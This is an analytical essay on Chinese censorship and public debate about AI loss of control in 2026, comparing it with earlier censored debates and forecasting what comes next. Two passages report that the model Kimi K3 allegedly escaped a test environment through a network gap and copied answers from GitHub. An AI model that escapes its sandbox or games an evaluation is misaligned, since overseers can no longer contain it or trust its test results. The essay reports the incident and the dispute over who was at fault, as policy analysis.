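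The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) concludes that Beijing is less worried about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, better monitoring, domestic technology and tighter management of data and online information. The last of these matters for the debate itself, because if officials count whatever stirs up opinion online as an AI risk, they can restrict discussion of AI in the name of AI safety.

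### Which criticism of AI censors have removed

The clearest examples of censorship come from Wang, the human rights researcher who described the silencing of the law professor Lao Dongyan. She reports that the authorities have censored articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools and articles asking whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world. They also removed articles warning that AI would lower the quality of creative work.

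None of these articles concerned loss of control. The first two kinds questioned the state's restrictions on technology. Lao wrote about state surveillance, where the danger was that the technology would work as its owners intended. In 2023 a man went to a Halloween parade in Shanghai dressed as a surveillance camera, and people saw the police questioning him. The public never learned what happened to him afterwards.

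People can complain more easily about harm done by employers or criminals. Wang finds that worries about lost jobs and scams appear in Chinese public discussion, especially when writers present them as a matter of responsible governance. A court ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken over his job, and the ruling was widely discussed as a way to balance innovation with workers' rights. The deleted articles about creative work don't fit this pattern well, because they were not about the state. Perhaps censors saw them as attacks on the government's campaign to spread AI through the economy.

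Loss of control in the strict sense is on the safer side of this line, at least while it remains hypothetical. In the usual scenario a machine is at fault, and most of the known incidents have involved American companies. Chinese models have also been involved in incidents. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British test environment, according to The Straits Times. But no Chinese system is known to have harmed the public by escaping control, so nobody has yet had to ask which Chinese company or regulator was responsible.

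### October to December 2026

The subject remained visible for the rest of the year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists briefings in October on a new safety department at ByteDance, the effect of AI on employment, and draft AI laws written by experts.

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post cautions that readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that the article does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as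 a burst of intelligence.

The *Qiushi* article came three days before Xi met Trump at a summit in Shenzhen. In Washington in September, the two had agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", though the Chinese account gave few details. Given its timing, the article may have been partly a signal to Washington. Framework 3.0 could be read the same way, since TC260 published it in English as well as Chinese shortly before the September summit. But *Qiushi* is mainly a journal for Party officials, who could now cite it when discussing human extinction.

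Chinese companies were meanwhile talking openly about recursive self-improvement as a goal. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the concept "a very plain idea". Two months earlier, TC260 had described the same process as a reason for vigilance. In its framework, TC260 asked for attention to such work but did not forbid it, so the companies were not openly defying the regulator.

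On 6 December, 142 days after Xi's speech, two large Chinese portals were still carrying articles on AI loss of control. *前沿AI以后发展成超级智能，真的会反噬人类生存吗？* (数码评审团, 2026) discusses whether superintelligence would turn against human survival and concludes that this depends on people. According to a note at the end, AI generated the text, so its quotations from experts are weak evidence of what they think. *别再把AI当外星生物* (网易, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind paper as a reply to predictions of doom. Readers could thus find both the fear and the case against it. No restriction aimed at the subject is known from the period between the speech and 6 December.

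### A narrow debate or a missing one

Lee (2026) gives a qualified yes to the question in the paper's title, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological competition. According to Lee, Americans argue about how fast AI should advance compared with people's ability to test and secure it, while the main Chinese argument is about how to balance speed with control. The leadership wants AI in use everywhere but fears that its spread will weaken the Party's hold on information and social order.

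Lee finds these priorities in different parts of the bureaucracy. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC prioritize control. The state planning commission and the industry ministry prioritize speed, and they are carrying out a plan that aims for the use of AI agents and similar products to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The division is rough, since the industry ministry also helps write rules on AI content. But it helps explain why a slowdown has so little support in the government, since the agencies that prioritize speed want faster adoption and those that prioritize control can get it without a slowdown.

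The people who worry most about loss of control form a third and much weaker group. It includes researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, who have drawn up "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. Companies do some safety work but publish little of it, so outsiders have few facts about Chinese models to discuss. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly tests its models for the most serious risks but doesn't publish the results. A Chinese developer has more to fear from a chatbot that says something politically sensitive, which can put the company out of business, than from a catastrophe that may never happen.

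Writing in June 2026, three weeks before Xi's speech in Shanghai, Wang says the debate is missing in China because the state has removed the people who would hold it. In the United States, unions, parents' groups, environmentalists and digital rights organisations put pressure on AI companies, sometimes in court. Xi's government has dismantled most of the organisations that might do this in China, and the leaders of AI companies have learned to leave the large questions to the state.

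Public opinion seems to support a milder explanation. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of respondents in China said that the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that warnings of doom strike many people in China as remote and Western, partly because they expect their government to shut down any AI that misbehaves. Wang replies that such opinions form in a country where people seldom read the case against official policy. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't show that reading that case would change their minds. The enthusiasm for Liu's post suggests that at least some of the distrust of American warnings is sincere.

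Lee and Wang are mostly describing different people. Lee describes a debate among officials, researchers and companies, and they have published differing views since late 2025. A state think tank calls loss of control a fairly low priority, a legal scholar wants emergency powers against it, and Huawei's chairman thinks China should move faster. Wang describes the absence of the public, who would have to live with the results, and Xi's speech has not brought them into the debate. Nearly everyone quoted on loss of control in China since then works for the state, a university, a media outlet or an AI company. Xi's formula that AI must stay under human control also leaves open which humans will control it, a question that Lee raises and that Lao Dongyan had in effect been asking since 2019.

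## How the AI discussion compares with the earlier cases

By 6 December 2026, 142 days after Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai, people in China were still discussing AI loss of control, and nobody had reported a restriction. Most of the earlier debates were restricted much sooner. In the table, "probably" marks triggers inferred from timing.

| Case | Who opened it | Time to first known restriction | Trigger | Who could still speak | What stayed excluded | Policy that followed |
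|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | Party leadership | 5 days | Probably fear of unrest | Newspapers, doctors | Central leaders, censorship, expert reviews of the response | Disease reporting system |
| Contaminated milk, 2008 | A Shanghai newspaper, then the central government | Under 3 weeks | Unknown | Newspapers | The Olympic reporting ban, parents who organised | Food Safety Law |
| Smog, 2013 | Central government, state media | About a year or more | Unknown | Officials, newspapers, most users | Street protest, state oil companies, central leaders | Monitoring network, coal controls |
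| GM food, 2014 | Xi | Nearly 3½ years | Legislature's session, in one province | Scientists and celebrities on both sides | Little known | Seed licences in 2023 |
| "Under the Dome", 2015 | Environment ministry, *People's Daily* website | About 1 day | Probably audience size and the coming legislature | Users, without the film | The film, blame for the central government | Reforms already under way |
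| Vaccines, 2018 | A WeChat article, then the premier and Xi | 1–2 days after Xi spoke | Probably the official investigation | Media using official copy | Earlier scandals, petitioning parents | Vaccine law |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | He Jiankui, state media | Within 5 weeks | Probably official embarrassment | Scientists | Probably his official backers | Criminal ban |
| COVID-19 cover-up, 2020 | Xi | 14 days | Xi's order to control opinion | Registered media | Independent reporters, central leaders' role | Police apology over Li Wenliang |
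| Zero-COVID, 2020–22 | Nobody | Never opened | None | Critics of local excesses | Doubts about the policy | Policy dropped |
| Cooking oil, 2024 | A state newspaper | 9 days | Probably private tracking of tankers | Licensed media | Independent use of tracking data | Transport standard |
| Generic medicines, 2025 | Doctors on advisory bodies | Up to 9 days | Probably a doctor's analysis of approval data | Advisers, licensed media | Individuals who used the data | More choice of brands |
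| Kindergarten lead poisoning, 2025 | Provincial government | None known | None | Parents, users | Unknown | Arrests, disciplinary cases |
| AI loss of control, 2026 | Regulators, then Xi | None known after 142 days | None | Scientists, companies, state media | In practice, a general slowdown | Safety framework 3.0 |

Eleven of the earlier debates opened, and eight of those faced a restriction within five weeks. Each of the eight began with an event, such as an outbreak, a bad product or a film. The debates about smog and GM food lasted far longer, and both concerned continuing subjects that no single investigation could settle. So far, AI loss of control resembles these two subjects. The kindergarten case is a partial exception to the pattern, because it began with an event but has no known restriction.

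Censors can also stop discussion of one event and leave the wider subject open. They removed "Under the Dome" while newspapers went on discussing smog. The AI discussion could therefore last for years even if officials cut short the argument over each accident within days.

### Reasons to expect a long discussion

Xi used the words himself, so an editor who prints them can cite him. The vaccine scandal is the strongest evidence against this argument, because his condemnation protected that debate for only a day or two. But his remarks on AI are more like his remarks on GM food, since they state a principle and leave open how to carry it out.

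This protection could weaken as the principle turns into policy. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Regulators have already started on AI agents. In May the CAC issued joint guidelines that, according to The Straits Times, list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and require developers to improve their ability to block improper behaviour and recover from it. Anyone who called such rules a failure would, like critics of zero-COVID, be criticising a policy that officials had to defend.

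Diplomacy gives officials another reason to keep the subject open. Unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts have covered loss of control for several years, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University. Silencing the subject at home would be awkward when Chinese experts discuss it abroad. Of the earlier cases, COVID-19 fits this reasoning worst, since WeChat blocked even a phrase from the foreign ministry's own briefing.

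Analysts also disagree about how useful it is to raise loss of control in diplomacy. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress with Beijing, and thinks proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing AI are more likely to succeed. Paul Triolo, in the same collection, calls Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking. If Graylin is right, diplomats would lose little from a smaller domestic discussion.

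The people who discuss loss of control also have no mass following to organise, and many have official standing. The Carnegie Endowment describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as a network of institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. But Xia Zhimin, the Hangzhou doctor who compared published data on generic medicines, had no mass following either, and censors removed his article. The lack of a following seems to protect a subject better than it protects a person who finds a new fact. An engineer who published a Chinese model's failed safety tests would be in much the same position as Xia.

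Concern about jobs could still draw large numbers of people into the discussion of AI. In 2024 a Wuhan taxi company complained publicly that robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu were taking drivers' livelihoods, and the complaint became a leading topic online. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that he also heard of drivers repeatedly ordering the robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute. He found no mention of this online, so it may have been a rumour, or censors may have removed all mentions of it.

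Several people in China's AI policy community told Sheehan that the outcry changed official thinking. He also had roughly a dozen of them rank seven AI risks, and they put job losses sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026. The sample is tiny, but official newspapers showed a similar shift. *Science and Technology Daily* ran a headline saying that both AI and anxiety about technology must be controllable. If the public came to treat job losses and loss of control over AI as a single grievance, censors would have reason to treat them as one too.

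### Reasons to expect narrow limits

AI is a strategic industry, so opposing it should be dangerous. Yet the state let people attack GM food for years, although it backed that technology too. China could import GM soybeans during that debate, however, and the critics mainly targeted foreign companies. China cannot rely on imports for AI, and critics of the industry would be attacking Chinese companies.

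Officials also have a historical reason to see delay as dangerous. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* compares today's fears about AI with the mass layoffs of the 1990s, when slowing development was never an option for policymakers. The essay cites a saying Mao adapted from Stalin, that those who fall behind get beaten. An analyst told China Media Project that Chinese leaders used to treat AI governance mainly as a matter of managing public opinion and now see it as a matter of national power. That change has helped safety concerns get attention, but it also makes anyone who criticizes the whole industry seem to be criticizing the country's strength.

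Calls to slow AI development are now associated with the United States. The smog debate shows that a foreign origin need not end a debate, since the PM2.5 campaign relied on readings from the US embassy, but the embassy did not ask China to do anything. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to stop chip smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres. A Chinese scientist who wanted a slowdown would have to explain away his forecast, quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

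The lack of local officials to blame is the weakest reason. Lorentzen's model implies that a debate without them is less useful to the centre, but the debate over GM food had no local culprits and lasted longer than any other in the table. AI may also have local officials to blame. Graylin found that local governments give AI companies offices, some computing power and access to provincial leaders, and want shares in start-ups. If an accident happened, these officials would have the same reasons to hide it as the officials who protected Sanlu, and once it became public they would be convenient to blame.

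### Comparisons by other writers

The closest published comparison is pessimistic. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, Drexel and Kelley (2023) argue that Chinese censorship produces "disaster amnesia". The state hides accidents or limits reporting on them, so the public forgets them and companies and officials face little pressure to become more careful. People then see few risks in new technology, and the next accident is more likely and is handled worse. Their examples include SARS, contaminated milk, a high-speed train crash near Wenzhou in 2011, the gene-edited babies and COVID-19.

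The early cover-up of COVID-19, seventeen years after SARS, supports Drexel and Kelley's argument. They are less convincing on the milk scandal, where they play down the reforms, and they leave out smog, which people kept discussing as the air improved. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that relatively few people in China were warning about AI and that the treatment of earlier whistleblowers probably discouraged others. The first point is out of date, but her explanation still applies to employees who know something the public does not.

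In *China on AI Job Loss*, Stephen G. thinks AI job losses could follow a more encouraging precedent. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps set deadlines so short that riders broke traffic rules to meet them. State media criticised the companies, and in the summer of 2021 the government told them to loosen the deadlines and required companies to file details of their algorithms.

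ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* found a similar change over self-driving vehicles. Xinhua had compared opponents to workers who smashed knitting machines, but state outlets later began to treat the same fears as a legitimate governance problem. These examples show complaints changing policy without an organised movement. But they all involve people who could lose their jobs, and there is no such group yet for loss of control.

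Neither Drexel and Kelley nor Stephen G. considers smog or GM food, the two earlier debates that the AI discussion most resembles. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains Chinese AI policy without referring to scandals. It divides the period since 2017 into four eras: light regulation until early 2020, a crackdown on technology companies until late 2022, looser rules until early 2025, and an unsettled period since the success of DeepSeek. On this view, how tightly officials regulate depends on the economy and on confidence in Chinese technology, and limits on public debate would presumably loosen and tighten with regulation.

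### What is likely to happen

These forecasts are judgements from a short list of cases. "Very likely" means about nine chances in ten, and "likely" about seven.

Scientists will very likely still be able to publish and lecture on AI loss of control in July 2027, a year after Xi's speech. Smog, GM food and even SARS were still permitted subjects a year after officials opened discussion of them. The authorities will likely have issued some order narrowing the discussion by then, though outsiders may never see it. The main forecast would be wrong if searches for AI loss of control were blocked for more than a month, or if established scientists' work on it were removed.

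If a film or essay about AI drew tens of millions of people and blamed Chinese companies or policy, censors would likely restrict it within a week, as they did with "Under the Dome" and the article "King of Vaccines". Pessimism alone might be enough to cause trouble, given the punishments described in The New York Times' *China Punishes ‘Excessively Pessimistic’ Social Media Users* (2025). A work that blamed American companies would likely survive, as Cui Yongyuan's film against GM food did. This forecast would be wrong if a hit film accusing named Chinese laboratories were still on the main video sites a month after release.

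If an AI accident involving a named Chinese company harmed people in China, officials would very likely let the public criticise the company at first. They would likely restrict independent investigation within two weeks, as happened with vaccines, cooking oil and generic medicines. This pattern fits least well with the kindergarten case, where the province's leaders gained by exposing the culprits. Officials might gain less from exposing DeepSeek, which Graylin says is now partly state-owned. If engineers were openly publishing their own evidence a month after an official inquiry began, that would count against this forecast.

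A minor incident in August 2026 gave an early indication of how Chinese media might discuss AI loss of control. According to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), the American company Frontier Security said that Moonshot's model Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment through a gap in the network settings and copied the answers from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 asked in the headline of its report, *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！* (2026), whether this was loss of control (失控) or a flawed test.

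The newspaper named Moonshot, which declined to comment, and reported Frontier Security's accusation that the model lacked internal safeguards. It also reported the British AI Security Institute's statement that Frontier Security had set up the test wrongly. The newspaper stressed that Kimi K3, unlike some American models, had not attacked anyone. A former Hugging Face manager told the newspaper that independent bodies should audit AI companies. So a Chinese newspaper can print 失控 beside a Chinese company's name, at least when nobody has been hurt and foreigners disagree about who was at fault.

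Scholars will very likely remain free to propose giving the state power to halt particular dangerous AI systems. A public campaign for a general pause would very likely have its posts deleted or face harsher measures, because it would challenge national policy, as critics of zero-COVID did, and would also need people to organise. Company leaders are unlikely to start one, because the authorities can act against them personally. Wang reports that the authorities barred executives of Manus, a Chinese AI company, from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta. The forecast that a campaign would be censored would be wrong if a petition for a general pause by well-known Chinese scientists circulated widely and stayed online for a month. It would also no longer apply if Beijing and Washington agreed to slow AI development together, since censors changed sides on zero-COVID within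 weeks of the policy's end.

The next Party congress is due in the second half of 2027. Censorship will very likely tighten beforehand, and officials will likely tell media to play down alarming AI stories, especially about jobs. The press bans before the 2003 legislative session and the 2008 Olympics support this forecast, as does the suppression of doubts about zero-COVID in 2022. The cooking oil exposé is an exception, because it appeared two weeks before a major Party meeting. If test posts in September 2027 showed that alarming AI articles were as easy to publish and find as a year earlier, the forecast about AI stories would be wrong.

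### Objections to reasoning from these cases

The comparison rests on only eleven openings, some of which overlap. Xi spoke early in only three of them, which lasted nearly three and a half years, 14 days, and a day or two, so his involvement alone could support almost any prediction.

The famous cases may also be unusual. Suppose that officials opened 100 subjects over twenty years and that 20 became famous, of which censors restricted 16. If the other 80 attracted little interest and no censorship, censors would have restricted 80 percent of the famous cases but only 16 percent of all cases. Loss of control, which mostly specialists discuss, could be closer to the other 80. But the famous cases could also understate censorship, because a debate that censors ended within hours might never have become known.

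Censorship tools have changed since most of these cases. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the shift from human reviewers to AI as the number of Chinese internet users grew to 1.05 billion by 2023. Because software now blocks more posts before publication, the time to the first known restriction is a weaker measure for the AI discussion than it was for the smog debate. Some posts about AI may have been blocked during the 142 days without a known restriction.

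AI loss of control has not yet produced visible victims in China. Tsinghua CISS contrasts AI with climate change, which has measurable indicators and a growing scientific consensus, and calls AI risk "a blank canvas". The smog debate gained much of its force from one number that anybody could look up. Loss of control has no comparable number, which leaves little evidence for the public to cite or for officials to suppress. GM food also lacked proven victims and such a number, and people argued about it for years, which suggests that the absence of both helps a debate last. Their absence may also explain why the argument over GM food took so long to change anything.
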